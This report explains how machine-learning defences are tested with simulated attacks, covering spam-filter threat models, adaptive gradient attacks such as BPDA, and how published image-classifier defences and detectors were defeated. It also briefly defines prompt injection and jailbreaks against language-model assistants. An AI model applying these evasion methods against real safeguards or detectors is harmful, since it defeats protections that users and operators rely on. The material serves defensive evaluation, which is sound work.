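# Testing machine-learning defences with simulated attacks before deployment

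## Defences, attackers and simulated attacks

Machine-learning systems learn their behaviour from examples, while ordinary software follows rules written by a programmer, and this gives attackers some unusual openings. An attacker can craft an input that the system handles wrongly, or query a trained model until its outputs reveal something about its training data. A defence is any change to a model, its training or its surroundings that its designers intend to stop a stated kind of attack. The designers can test a defence with a simulated attack, in which they or testers working for them attack the system, with permission, before anyone relies on it and count how often they succeed.

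Defences come in two kinds. Robustness defences keep people from manipulating what a model does, and a spam filter is a simple example. A basic filter gives each word a weight, positive for words common in spam and negative for words common in ordinary mail. It adds up the weights of the words in an email and blocks the email if the total is zero or more. A spammer who works out that "cheap" raises the total can write "che4p" instead, an example from *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2014). The altered email is an adversarial example, which is an input that someone has changed, often slightly, so that a model misclassifies it. Images can be altered in the same way. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks from the US standards institute NIST, mentions altered stop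 signs that a vision system mistook for speed-limit signs.

An assistant that reads its user's email, and can send email too, needs robustness of a different sort. An incoming message might contain text telling the assistant to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. This is prompt injection: instructions hidden in data a model reads, which turn it against its user's wishes. A jailbreak is an input with which a user gets a model to do what its developer has forbidden. The two are easy to mix up, and Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, separate them by asking who is working against whom. In a jailbreak the user works against the developer; in a prompt injection an outsider works against the user. (Usage varies. Vassilev and colleagues use "prompt injection" more broadly and would file the email case under "indirect prompt injection".)

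Privacy defences keep data from leaking. Suppose a hospital trains a model on the records of patients with one particular disease, then lets outside researchers query it. An attacker could do harm without extracting a whole record by using membership inference, an attack that determines whether a given record was in a model's training data. If a patient's record was in this model's training data, the attacker learns that the patient has the disease. The hospital might respond by limiting how much any one patient's record can affect the model, which is the idea behind differential privacy.

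### The threat model

The claim "this filter is safe against spammers" is too vague to test. It sets no limit on what a spammer can change, and a spammer who could change everything could send a friendly letter about the weather, which the filter would rightly let through. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) makes the general scientific point that without a threat model, a claim about a defence is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute. A threat model is a written statement of the attacker's goal, knowledge, abilities and budget. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2014) gives one for a spam filter, roughly as follows.

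The spammer's goal is to maximise the share of spam that the filter classifies as legitimate. Another attacker might want to get a single message through, or to make the filter block so much legitimate mail that people switch it off. The designer would learn little about such attacks from a test built for the first goal.

As to knowledge, the spammer has all of it: which words the filter counts, how it combines them, every weight, and the threshold.

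The spammer can insert or disguise any word in the spam, but cannot change other people's legitimate emails or the data used to train the filter. That last assumption may not hold in practice, because a filter that keeps retraining on incoming mail is trained partly on what spammers send.

The budget is the maximum number of words the spammer may change in each email. Biggio, Fumera and Roli count it among the abilities, but it helps to keep it separate because testers will want to vary it. Suppose "pills" has a weight of +3, "cheap" +2, "meeting" −2, and every other word 0. A message containing both "cheap" and "pills" scores 5. With two changes, such as disguising both words, the spammer can lower the score only to 0, and the filter still blocks the message. A third change, adding "meeting", lowers it to −2, and the message gets through. The filter is therefore secure against this spammer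 with a budget of two but not three, so a report that calls it secure is incomplete without the budget.

Budgets also cover attempts and computing time, and the limit on computing time should be generous. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) treats two defences as equally robust if a successful attack takes one second to produce on one and ten seconds on the other. Nasr and colleagues go much further, saying that a defence should not count as secure on grounds of computational difficulty if a cluster of graphics processors can break it in a day. The cap on changed words, by contrast, reflects a real constraint on spam, since an email with too many disguised words no longer sells anything.

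Carlini and colleagues insist that once the designers have written down the threat model, the attackers must keep to it too. If the designers claimed security against two changed words, a tester who gets through by changing three has learned something, perhaps that the claim is too narrow to be very useful, but hasn't broken the defence.

The hospital's model also needs a threat model, with different entries. The attacker wants to know whether a named patient's record was in the training data. The attacker already has that record from another source and can send the model up to, say, a thousand queries and read the answers.

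### What the attacker can see

The attacker's knowledge is the part of the threat model that designers are most tempted to define in their own favour. An attacker with white-box access sees the model's inner workings, while one with black-box access sees only its outputs. Vassilev and colleagues call access between these two gray-box, such as when an attacker knows a model's architecture but not its parameters. Black-box access also varies in how much the outputs reveal. A spammer who can read the filter's score learns after each edit whether it helped, while one who sees only "blocked" or "delivered" has to guess.

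Designers of a defence should, on the standard view, assume that the attacker knows how it works. This principle comes from cryptography and dates from 1883, when Kerckhoffs set out six requirements for army ciphers in *La cryptographie militaire*. The second is that the system must not depend on secrecy and can fall into enemy hands without harm, which Claude Shannon later shortened to "the enemy knows the system". By "system" Kerckhoffs meant the tables, codebooks and devices. If many people carry these, an army might lose a set in any skirmish. The key can be kept secret instead, because correspondents can change it. Petitcolas (2023) generalises the lesson in *Kerckhoffs’ Principle*: every secret is a possible point of failure, so a system should have few of them and they should be easy to replace.

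Carlini and colleagues set two conditions on anything a machine-learning defence keeps secret. The defender must be able to replace the secret easily if it leaks, and an attacker who queries the system must not be able to work it out. Random noise drawn anew for every input can meet both conditions, because an attacker can know how the defender draws the noise without knowing the next draw. A single random quantity that the defender picks once and adds to every output fails the second condition, because the attacker can recover it by subtracting the output they expected from the output they got.

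By this standard the weights of a spam filter make a poor key, because replacing them means retraining and a spammer may not need the exact values. Biggio and colleagues, working with support vector machines (a common type of classifier), found that an attacker can train a substitute model and use it to plan attacks that reliably evade the real one. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* sets a minimum for any threat model, in which the attacker knows the architecture and the training algorithm and can send queries. Many testers go further and grant full white-box access, which may well be more than a real spammer has. Still, a defence that holds against an attacker who can see everything should also hold against one who can't, while success against the weaker attacker doesn't show that the defence would hold against the stronger one.

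### Static and adaptive attacks

Once testers have settled the threat model, they need attacks. The easiest source is a static test set, a fixed collection of known attacks that testers reuse without change against each defence. It is quick to use and gives every defence the same test. But its attacks were included because they worked on earlier systems, and a new defence may stop those exact attacks and little else. If the set is full of emails that say "che4p", a designer can get a perfect score by adding "che4p" to the filter's word list, but the filter will still be vulnerable to "ch3ap".

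An adaptive attack is one designed or tuned against the particular defence under test. The tester studies how the defence works, tries something that might get past it, and adjusts the attack based on the result. This follows more or less directly from Kerckhoffs's principle, because an attacker who knows the design will use it. Running a well-known attack with its default settings doesn't count, even if it worked well elsewhere, because its inventors tuned those settings to older defences, as Carlini and colleagues point out.

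### What a test measures

The result of a test is usually an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts, or of targets, on which the attack reaches its stated goal. Counting targets instead of attempts can change the rate greatly. If an attack works on average once in a hundred independent tries, its success rate per attempt is 1%. If the attacker gets a hundred tries at each target, the attack succeeds on about 63% of targets, since 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63. Two rates can therefore both be correct and still not be comparable. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, liken such mismatches to comparing one treatment's two-year survival rate with another's three-year rate.

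Testers must also decide how to combine the results of several attacks into one figure. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that they try three attacks on each of ten spam emails, with every attack kept within the permitted number of changes.

| Attack | Emails that get through | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Disguise words typical of spam | 1, 2, 3 | 30% |
| Add words typical of ordinary mail | 3, 4, 5, 6 | 40% |
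| Shuffle the word order | none | 0% |

The average of the three rates, about 23%, is almost meaningless because it depends on which attacks are included. Shuffling can't work on a filter that only adds up word weights. Leaving it out would raise the average to 35%, and adding three more useless attacks to the original three would lower it to about 12%, with no change to the filter. Real spammers also don't pick attacks at random, and they drop the ones that fail.

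The best single attack scores 40%, which is better but still too low. A spammer with white-box access can try every version of an email on a private copy of the filter and send whichever one passes. Emails 1 to 6 each fall to at least one attack, so this spammer succeeds on 60%. Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting this figure. Write *s*(*a*, *x*) = 1 if attack *a* succeeds on target *x*, and 0 if it doesn't. The number to report is then

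mean over *x* of [ max over *a* of *s*(*a*, *x*) ],

with the maximum taken separately for each target, inside the average. (If the threat model allows the spammer only one blind attempt per email, the 60% overstates what these attacks can do. The threat model decides.)

Now suppose that a fourth attack, which nobody tried, mixes disguised words and added words within the same limit and gets emails 1 to 9 through, and that no permitted attack does better. The filter's true weakness is then 90%, although the test measured it as 60%.

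The central difficulty is that a test measures the success of the best attack anyone tried, while the designer wants to know the success of the best attack the threat model allows. Every attack tried is one of those allowed, so the measured success cannot exceed the figure the designer wants, but it can fall below it. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) makes the same point in terms of a model's average loss under attack, and calls the difference the model's "obscurity" to the attack used. The difference can be very large. One image-classification defence examined in the paper, built around a denoiser, kept 75% accuracy under the kind of attack its designers had used for testing, but had 0% accuracy under a stronger attack.

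Testers can sometimes compute the best possible attack exactly. If a filter only adds up word weights, they can do this by changing the most heavily weighted words first until they reach the limit on changes. This is rarely possible for large neural networks, because there are too many permitted changes to search in full. Testers therefore search only some of them and may miss the best attack.

"Never exceed" needs two qualifications. First, ten emails are only a sample, and by chance they can make a filter look worse than it is. Second, a person or program has to judge what counts as a success. This is easy for spam, since the email either arrived or didn't. For a jailbreak, it means deciding whether an answer was harmful, and Chouldechova and colleagues stress that the judge is often a very imperfect stand-in for the standard the testers care about. A judge that calls harmless answers harmful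 will raise the measured rate, possibly above the true one. Testing more emails reduces the sampling error but doesn't correct the judge's mistakes.

### Attack-defence symmetry

The designer's work is therefore much like the spammer's. Both want to know which words the filter weights most heavily, and both can use the same program to find the easiest way past it. In this report, "attack-defence symmetry" means that attack research and defence research depend on the same knowledge and tools.

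The designer and the spammer need to know the same things, but they have different tasks. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" because the designer has to show that no permitted attack works, while the spammer needs only one that does. The spammer also acts after the designer has committed to a filter. But the designer has a complete view of the system from the start, which a real attacker may never get, and can repair a weakness before anyone else finds it.

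## Why designers attack their own defences

The designer can use that head start only by finding weaknesses before release, and the usual way of testing a classifier is poor at finding the ones an attacker would use. Designers collect labelled examples, train the classifier on some of them and count its mistakes on the rest. This method assumes that the data the classifier receives in use will follow the same distribution as the data its designer collected. If that holds, a filter that misses 2% of the test spam will also miss about 2% of the spam it receives after release. Biggio and colleagues question this assumption in the 2014 paper that supplied the spammer's threat model above.

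Spammers break the assumption that future mail will resemble past mail, because they change their messages to get past the filter. Nobody has a reason to write "che4p" until some filter starts blocking "cheap". Data also drift without an attacker, for instance when people start writing about a new product, but only a spammer's changes tend to be ones the filter misclassifies. A bigger sample of last year's mail wouldn't show the designer what those changes will be.

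A designer who waits for attacks before responding learns about each new one only after someone has used it. Biggio and colleagues call the resulting cycle the reactive arms race. A spammer studies the filter and finds a way past it. The designer studies the spam that got through, then retrains the filter or adds new features, and the spammer starts again. Spam filtering and malware detection both developed like this, with attacks growing more varied and sophisticated.

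The paper recommends a proactive arms race, in which the designer acts as both attacker and defender before release. The designer works out the most relevant threats, simulates them, measures the damage and adds countermeasures where the damage warrants it. Spammers will still look for holes, but finding one should take more time, skill and money, which would delay each round of the reactive race.

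### Eight filters that looked the same

Biggio and colleagues tried this on real email. They took the earliest 20,000 messages from a public collection of about 75,000, trained filters on the older half and tested them on the newer half. They compared eight filters, pairing each of two methods for learning word weights (a linear support vector machine and logistic regression) with vocabularies of 1,000, 2,000, 10,000 and 20,000 words. Each filter's score was in effect the share of spam it caught, averaged over only low false-alarm rates, from 0 to 10%, because blocking legitimate mail does more harm than letting spam through.

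Without an attack, the eight filters scored much the same, and a designer could have picked any of them. The researchers then simulated the spammer from their threat model and gradually raised the number of words it could change. Every filter failed completely at between 30 and 50 changed words. Before that point, they declined at very different rates, and logistic regression with 20,000 words was clearly the best at every step. These filters only add up word weights, so the researchers could compute the best possible attack on each one. The differences therefore can't come from an attack that suited some filters better than others.

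Two filters that perform equally well without an attacker can perform differently against one. Suppose both give a spam message a score of 5. The first adds 3 for each of two words and subtracts 1 for a third, while the second adds 1 for each of six words and subtracts 1 for a seventh. If the spammer disguises two of the incriminating words, the first filter's score drops to −1 and the message gets through, but the second filter's score only drops to 3. A spammer who can only disguise words would have to change all six incriminating words to get past the second filter.

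In the paper's study of network intrusion detection, simulated attacks reversed the ranking of two settings, whereas in the spam test they broke a tie. The detector learns what normal traffic looks like and raises an alarm at anything unusual. Because it keeps learning from live traffic, an attacker can feed it harmless packets that resemble a planned intrusion. The designer must choose a setting, γ, which controls how closely the model fits individual training examples. Without an attack, γ = 0.5 did slightly better than γ = 0.01. It did worse once the attacker's packets made up about 1% of the training data, because a model that fits every example closely also learns to accept whatever lies near the planted ones. With γ = 0.01, performance hardly changed until the attacker's share passed 30%.

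Biggio and colleagues conclude that the designer should give up a little ordinary accuracy and choose 0.01, unless an attacker couldn't realistically supply more than 1% of the training data. The simulation can't determine whether an attacker could realistically supply that much.

### What the two sides share

With neural networks, attackers and designers use almost literally the same procedure. A network learns by gradient descent. The computer works out how a small change in each weight would change the model's error (these rates of change make up the gradient) and then nudges all the weights in the direction that reduces it. Write *L*(*θ*, *x*, *y*) for the error of a model with weights *θ* on an input *x* whose correct answer is *y*, and *η* for a small step size. One step of training and one step of a basic attack are then

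training: *θ* ← *θ* − *η* ∇<sub>*θ*</sub> *L*(*θ*, *x*, *y*)

attack: *x* ← *x* + *η* ∇<sub>*x*</sub> *L*(*θ*, *x*, *y*).

The attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the input in the direction that increases the error, keeping the change within the allowed limit. In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Nicholas Carlini said, "If you can train your model, you can attack your model." This surprised him as a security researcher, because nobody can run gradient descent on an ordinary compiled program to find its bugs.

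Designers also use attacks to build their defences. In adversarial training, they generate adversarial examples while the model is learning and teach it the right answers to them. They then attack the defended model. Goodfellow and Papernot, in *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?*, compared this to a game of whack-a-mole. They reported that models trained against fast one-step attacks usually resisted new examples of the same kind but usually fell to slower attacks that took many steps.

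### Where the symmetry fails

The attacker's biggest advantage is moving second. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) explain why in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. Suppose a spammer has to commit to a procedure, such as replacing every "a" with "4", before the designer builds the filter. Any such procedure produces a fixed distribution of emails, so the designer can collect samples, train on them and test the filter in the ordinary way. But if the spammer moves second and chooses changes by looking at the filter's weights, the designer has no fixed distribution to sample from, because each new filter leads to a different one.

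Designers are also at a disadvantage because they must ensure that no attack succeeds. Goodfellow and Papernot attribute much of this difficulty to the number of possible inputs. A model normally receives only a tiny fraction of them, but an attacker can choose from the rest.

This imbalance isn't inevitable, since in cryptography the defender seems to have the advantage under reasonable assumptions, such as a correct implementation. Goodfellow and Papernot find differential privacy similarly encouraging because its guarantee holds whatever the attacker knows or can do, even for attacks that nobody has invented yet. Designers have no such proof for most robustness defences, so they have to test them with attacks.

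### Attackers nobody has met

Designers have to decide how capable the simulated attacker should be. Biggio and colleagues also tested a system that checks a person's face and fingerprint together. At a setting that should have let in one impostor in 1,000, a fake face alone raised the share to 10% and a fake fingerprint alone raised it to about 70%, though many people had believed that an impostor would have to fake both. The researchers assumed perfect copies that would score exactly like the real thing, without making any fake fingers, and they granted that this might be too pessimistic.

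Gilmer and colleagues found a more serious problem of this sort in research on adversarial images. In well over fifty papers, the attacker receives a randomly chosen image and may alter it only within a small mathematical limit, often so that a person won't notice the change. They looked for a real product or service where an attacker would face this restriction and found no compelling example. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. Signs also blow down, so the car has to cope with missing ones anyway. Pirates who stream boxing matches visibly crop the picture, since their viewers don't mind.

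An unrealistic simulated attacker can be too weak. Gilmer and colleagues tested the leading defence for images of handwritten digits, which had survived many attacks that stayed within the usual limit on changes to an image. They dropped the limit and required only that the digit stay readable. When they altered the background pixels, the defence's accuracy fell to 0%. They also drew a line across the image at a random angle, without access to the model's weights, and typically needed about six queries to cause an error.

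In the paper's simplest attack, the attacker submits unmodified images until the model makes a mistake. Any defence with a non-zero error rate is open to this, and many of the defences reviewed in the paper had raised the error rate on ordinary images, making the attack easier. Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, disagrees, arguing that the amount of error matters less for security than whether an attacker can find the errors easily and repeat them. He thinks designers should weigh ordinary accuracy against accuracy under attack according to the conditions they expect in use.

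Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, looked for evidence of what attackers do. They used data from a commercial detector of phishing pages, fake company sites built to steal passwords. The detector had marked 9,174 pages as uncertain in July 2022, and the researchers reviewed about half of them to find 100 that looked like deliberate evasion. The most common tricks were changing how the company's name was written (25 pages), blurring its logo (23) and cropping (20). None of these requires computing gradients, and phishers have used similar tricks for decades.

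The researchers admit that they can't rule out the use of gradients. The sample also came only from pages that the detector couldn't classify confidently. The detector would presumably have confidently classified a really good adversarial example as safe, so the sample would have missed it. The study is decent evidence that crude tricks are common and partly work, but weaker evidence that sophisticated ones are absent.

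Apruzzese and colleagues also describe four layers that a spammer on Facebook has to get past, which look in turn for automation, fake or stolen accounts, abnormal activity and forbidden content. The automation layer blocks the rapid, repeated queries that many simulated black-box attacks depend on, and a blocked spammer typically can't tell which layer was responsible. The claim that an attacker needs only one success may therefore be misleading even if it is true of the model alone, because the attacker has to succeed at least once at each layer of the system. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) extends the realism objection to network intrusion detection. Outsiders can't see a deployed detector's gradients, and its operators don't design it for outsiders to query, so the more practical threat is simple changes made without access to the detector.

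### What each kind of attacker can tell a designer

People can favour worst-case testing without believing that anyone would carry out the attacks. Carlini agrees that nobody will profit from making a model mistake a cat for guacamole, as one well-known demonstration did. He uses the attacker to estimate the worst case, reasoning that if someone trying to cause a failure can't do it, chance won't either. This is a good argument as long as random changes to the input stay within the limits set for the attacker, but rain on a camera lens can alter an image far more than those limits typically allow.

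*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) answers the objection that gradient attacks are unrealistic by describing an attacker who has no gradients and instead tries random nearby changes, keeping whichever works best. This search would follow much the same path as a gradient attack, with more guesswork. On this view, gradients are mostly a convenience for the tester. If the tester's gradient attack succeeds, others could find the same weakness, though perhaps only with more effort than they would be willing to make.

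Evidence about real attackers, such as the records from July 2022, predicts next year's attacks only if attackers don't adapt. Biggio and colleagues found the same flaw in ordinary testing. Phishers may blur logos because blurring works, and a designer who defends against blurring should expect them to try something else.

Still, a worst-case test says nothing about how often anyone will attack, and a company needs some idea of that before it pays for a defence. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, set this out as a break-even calculation. Let an ordinary model have accuracy *A*, let a fraction *p* of its inputs be attacks, and assume that every attack on it succeeds. A robust model loses *z* in accuracy but makes no more errors on attacks than on anything else. If a successful attack costs *k* times as much as an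 ordinary error, and training costs are left out, the expected costs per input are

ordinary model: (1 − *p*)(1 − *A*) + *kp*

robust model: (1 − *p*)(1 − *A* + *z*) + *kp*(1 − *A* + *z*).

These are equal when *z* = *kpA* / (1 − *p* + *kp*). For *k* = 1 this reduces to *z* = *pA*. In Raff and colleagues' example, a model has 95% accuracy and faces attacks on 1% of its inputs, so the robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth having. Many robust models lose more accuracy than that, and they cost more to train, so Raff and colleagues advise most companies against building them.

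However, the advice depends heavily on *k*. If the 95% and 1% stay the same but an attack costs ten times as much as an ordinary error, the robust model breaks even at about 86%. Raff and colleagues say the two costs may differ by orders of magnitude, for example when a fraudster moves a loan to a country that won't return the money.

The two sides of the realism dispute mostly answer different questions. A company that wants to claim its filter withstands any two-word change needs the strongest two-word attack that testers can find, whether or not spammers currently use it. To decide whether to spend this year's money on that filter or on detecting blurred logos, the company needs records of real attacks and estimates of their cost. Apruzzese and colleagues think it is appropriate for researchers to assume that attackers have perfect knowledge, and reasonable for companies to put common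 threats first.

The worst case probably also deserves more weight when the defence is hard to change later. Designers can update a spam filter daily as spammers change their methods, but a model built into a device that people will keep for ten years is exposed to whatever attackers learn in that time.

Counting queries can be a misleading way to estimate the effort behind an attack, because an attack that uses fewer queries can take far more human work. Apruzzese and colleagues examined a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past seven detectors, in which four teams achieved perfect scores. The winners, a pair, used only 320 queries but took all 42 days. A lone contestant came third with 608 queries and finished by day 12.

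### Whether published attacks help attackers

A good attack that a designer builds to test a defence would also be useful to a spammer. About half of the 88 papers on attacks and defences that Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed came with public source code. The objection to building and publishing such attacks is that it saves criminals from having to develop their own.

One reply is that false security is worse, because people rely on a defence they believe in. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) write that later evaluations showed most of the past decade's improvised defences were flawed, and warn that research on language models may repeat the pattern. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* reports attacks that got around seven of nine defences accepted at a single conference.

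Carlini's talk describes a defended image classifier from a leading security conference that had 92% accuracy on ordinary images. When he ran the designers' own attack on a sample, accuracy rose to 100%. The designers offered an explanation for this in their paper. Carlini reasoned that following the gradient in the opposite direction should reduce accuracy. He changed one character of the code to reverse the direction, and accuracy fell to 5%.

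Cases like this justify building attacks and announcing that a defence has failed, but they don't show that anyone needs to publish a working attack straight away. Security researchers often report a flaw privately first and publish after the developer has had time to repair it. This is easiest before deployment, when the designer can fix the defence before anyone relies on it. It is hardest with models whose weights anyone can download, because developers have no effective way to update the safeguards on copies already in circulation (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026, *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*).

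Researchers can also publish the threat model, the general method and the success rates while withholding the working attack. That slows unskilled attackers more than skilled ones, who may be able to rebuild the attack from the description. It also makes the result harder to check. Apruzzese and colleagues mention DeepSec, a published evaluation of attacks and defences. Other researchers caught some of its flaws because they could read the code.

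The attackers in the phishing study seemed content with blurred logos, so publication may have done little harm so far, but Zhuo and colleagues think that this is about to change. They write about attacks on software in general, where skilled labour has long been scarce, so criminals either concentrated on a few valuable targets or sent the same crude attack to everyone. AI agents can make tailored attacks cheap, and the attacks don't need to succeed often. If an attempt costs *c* and a success brings in *v*, attacking is profitable whenever the success rate is above *c*/*v*. For example, if an attempt cost $1 and a success brought in $500, one success in 500 attempts would be enough to break even.

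Zhuo and colleagues conclude that defenders must train AI agents to attack before criminals have equally good ones. They argue that refusals and filters won't be enough, because an attacker who controls a copy of a model can remove them. They propose testing each attacking agent and using its measured ability to decide where it may operate. The agents would work only in isolated replicas of real systems, with every action logged. Developers would use the findings to produce patches and to train separate agents that only detect and repair flaws. They would release only these defensive agents.

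They consider several objections, including that criminals may be slow to adopt unreliable tools and that AI progress may stall. On adoption, they reply that imperfect tools have spread quickly before once they cut costs, and they cite a 2025 report by the AI company Anthropic on an espionage campaign orchestrated with AI. On a possible stall, they reply that current systems already strain existing defences and that planning around an optimistic guess would be risky.

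The harder objection is that attacking agents are difficult to contain. Zhuo and colleagues argue against relying on access controls partly because restricted models can leak or be copied, and a purpose-built attacking agent would be especially attractive to thieves. They admit that keeping such agents in responsible hands is a significant challenge, and suggest enforcing limits through the surrounding computer system instead of trusting the model to refuse. Releasing only the defensive agents would reduce the danger but not remove it, since attackers could also use an agent that finds flaws and explains their causes.

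## Testing robustness: building an attack to fit the defence

Testers rarely find the strongest attack on a defence ready-made, so they have to build it. For *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues read each defence's paper and source code to find out what it relied on. They expressed the attacker's goal as a number that a computer could raise or lower, and chose a method of searching for inputs that would change that number. Then they ran the search, investigated whatever went wrong, and revised the goal or the method. They defeated thirteen published defences, although the designers of almost all of them had already tried adaptive attacks.

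Researchers developed this procedure on image classifiers, which are the easiest models to attack automatically. Language models came later and have been harder to test.

### Following the gradient

The usual attack on an image classifier is projected gradient descent, which repeats the basic attack step many times. A common limit lets each colour value in the image, on a scale from 0 to 255, change by at most 8. The attack starts at a random point within the limit and repeats

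*x* ← clip( *x* + *α* · sign(∇<sub>*x*</sub> *L*(*θ*, *x*, *y*)) ).

The attack uses only the sign of the gradient, so every colour value moves by the same amount, *α*. "Clip" then pulls back any value that has gone past the limit.

This works only if the gradient indicates how to change the input to lower the score. Suppose a filter receives a number *x* between 0 and 1, rounds it to the nearest 0.1, and flags it if 2·round(*x*) − 1 is above 0. For *x* = 0.58, the rounded value is 0.6 and the score is 0.2, so the filter flags it. The attacker may change *x* by up to 0.1 and wants to lower the score. But 0.57 and 0.59 also round to 0.6, so a tiny change in *x* doesn't change the score. The gradient is therefore zero, so a naive attack leaves *x* unchanged, and a careless tester will report that the filter withstood the attack.

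A better attack keeps the rounding when it computes the score but treats round(*x*) as *x* when it computes the gradient. The score would then be 2*x* − 1, which has a gradient of 2. One step of size 0.05 downhill takes *x* to 0.58 − 0.05 × 2 = 0.48. The real filter rounds this to 0.5, gets a score of 0, and lets it through. The gradient used in the attack is slightly wrong, but it points the right way because rounding never moves a number far.

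*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* introduced this trick as Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation. The trick needs more steps than an attack with exact gradients, and the attack must still use the real operation when it computes the score. When the researchers replaced the operation in that step too, the attack worked far less well against one defence and failed completely against another.

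"Obfuscated gradients" is the paper's term for gradients that a defence's design makes useless to an attacker. Steps such as rounding "shatter" the gradients. Defences that add randomness make each gradient depend on one random draw, so the attacker averages the gradient over many draws. If a defence runs its input through a very long chain of computation, the gradient can shrink to nothing or grow out of control. The attacker can then search over a different set of variables, chosen to remove the steps that cause the problem.

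The researchers examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The researchers broke six of these completely and one partly, using attacks that stayed within the limits the defences' designers had set. One of the six defences randomly resized each image and padded its edges. Its designers had dismissed an attack covering many of the random choices as "computationally impossible", and measured 32.8% accuracy under the strongest attack they tried. An attack that averaged over the random choices reduced accuracy to 0%.

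Another defence, thermometer encoding, replaced each colour value with a row of ones and zeros, as a thermometer shows temperature by the height of a column. Combined with adversarial training, it kept 80% accuracy under its designers' attack but 30% under the new one. Adversarial training without the encoding did better, at 47%. The designers had trained the encoded model against an attack that the encoding itself weakened, so the model never learned to resist a strong one.

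The two defences that didn't obfuscate gradients both used adversarial training, and the researchers couldn't reduce the accuracy of either below the claimed level. That is a success for adversarial training, though 47% accuracy would still be too low for anyone relying on the classifier.

The original results for thermometer encoding suggested that the white-box attack used to test it was probably at fault. Adversarial examples made for a different model cut accuracy to 67%, whereas the white-box attack only cut it to 80%, and an attacker who knows more about the model should never do worse. The paper lists five such warning signs and cautions that they may not cover every case. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, object to a trend of treating the five signs as a sufficient test, because a defence can show none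 of them and still owe its apparent robustness to obfuscation.

### Finding what the defence relies on

Designers responded to these failures by testing their own defences with adaptive attacks. Tramèr and colleagues report that the share of defences tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. But many designers reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence, without considering what they would need to change for their own.

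One of the thirteen defences, k-Winners-Take-All, obfuscates gradients on purpose. In each layer of the network, it keeps the *k* largest values and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which values survive, so the model's output changes abruptly and its gradient is nearly useless. The designers reported 50% accuracy for a version with adversarial training. They had assumed that gradient attacks are always stronger than black-box ones. Their black-box test used adversarial examples made on a separately trained copy of the model, which is often a weak attack.

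Tramèr and colleagues first ran the standard gradient attack for 400 steps, where the designers had used 20 to 40. The error fluctuated wildly, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by luck. They then plotted the model's output close to a single image and saw flat stretches separated by sudden jumps. The gradient at any point described only the flat stretch around it. To recover the overall slope, they averaged the gradient over 20,000 random points near the image at each of 100 steps, which reduced the model's accuracy to 0.16%.

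Reading the code can matter as much as reading the paper. Another defence rejects an image if random noise changes the model's answer too much, or if changing the answer takes too many attack steps. In the designers' tests, attacks using two standard measures of the model's error had success rates of 8.5% and 32%, when such rates normally differ by a few percentage points. The gap made Tramèr and colleagues suspicious, so they read the code and found that the designers' gradient attack left out the sign operation, which made its steps tiny whenever the model was confident. The defence used the same routine to count attack steps, and would probably have worked better with the standard version.

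### Writing the goal as a number

Increasing the classifier's error can be the wrong goal for an attack if the defence also includes a detector. "The Odds are Odd" found that adversarial examples are less stable under noise than ordinary images, so its defence adds random noise to an image and checks whether the model's scores shift towards another class.

The examples they tested were indeed detectable, for two reasons. Attacks that maximise the error produce images about which the model is abnormally confident. Attacks that look for the smallest change stop at the boundary between two classes, where a little noise moves the image back into its original class. The designers tried an adaptive attack that averaged over the noise, but it still maximised the error, so the model was still abnormally confident about the images.

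Tramèr and colleagues changed the goal. For each image *x* they picked an ordinary image *x*<sub>*t*</sub> from another class and searched for an altered image *x*′ that minimised

‖*z*(*x*′) − *z*(*x*<sub>*t*</sub>)‖²,

where *z* is the model's list of class scores. An adversarial example with the same scores as an ordinary image is neither too confident nor too close to the boundary. The designers had claimed that the detector would catch 71.4% of adversarial examples. It caught 17% of these, or 10% in a more elaborate version with ten sources of noise. Once the testers also averaged their new goal over the noise, it caught none.

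A useful check on an attack's goal is whether reaching its best possible value would guarantee success. One of the thirteen defences has a separate detector for each class and chooses the class whose detector gives the highest score. The designers' attack tried to raise the highest score among the wrong classes. Suppose the right class scores 6 and the best wrong class scores 4. An attack that adds 10 to both raises the best wrong score to 14, but the right class still wins with 16. Tramèr and colleagues instead picked one wrong class at a time and maximised its lead over all the others, which reduced accuracy from 55% to 37%.

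They judged it reasonable to stop there because the defence was simple and showed no sign of masking its gradients. Doubling the number of steps and adding restarts also lowered accuracy by only about one more percentage point. They thought a much stronger attack was unlikely but didn't claim to have ruled one out.

Tramèr and colleagues mainly advise keeping attacks simple, even against complicated defences, because the tester can usually see why a simple attack failed. The designers of the noise-and-steps defence had combined four goals into one number, which is very hard to optimise because progress on one goal can undo progress on another. Tramèr and colleagues instead made an adversarial example that the model misclassified with high confidence, then used a binary search to move it back towards the original image until they found a point that passed both checks. This reduced accuracy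 to 0% with no detections.

### A standard minimum test

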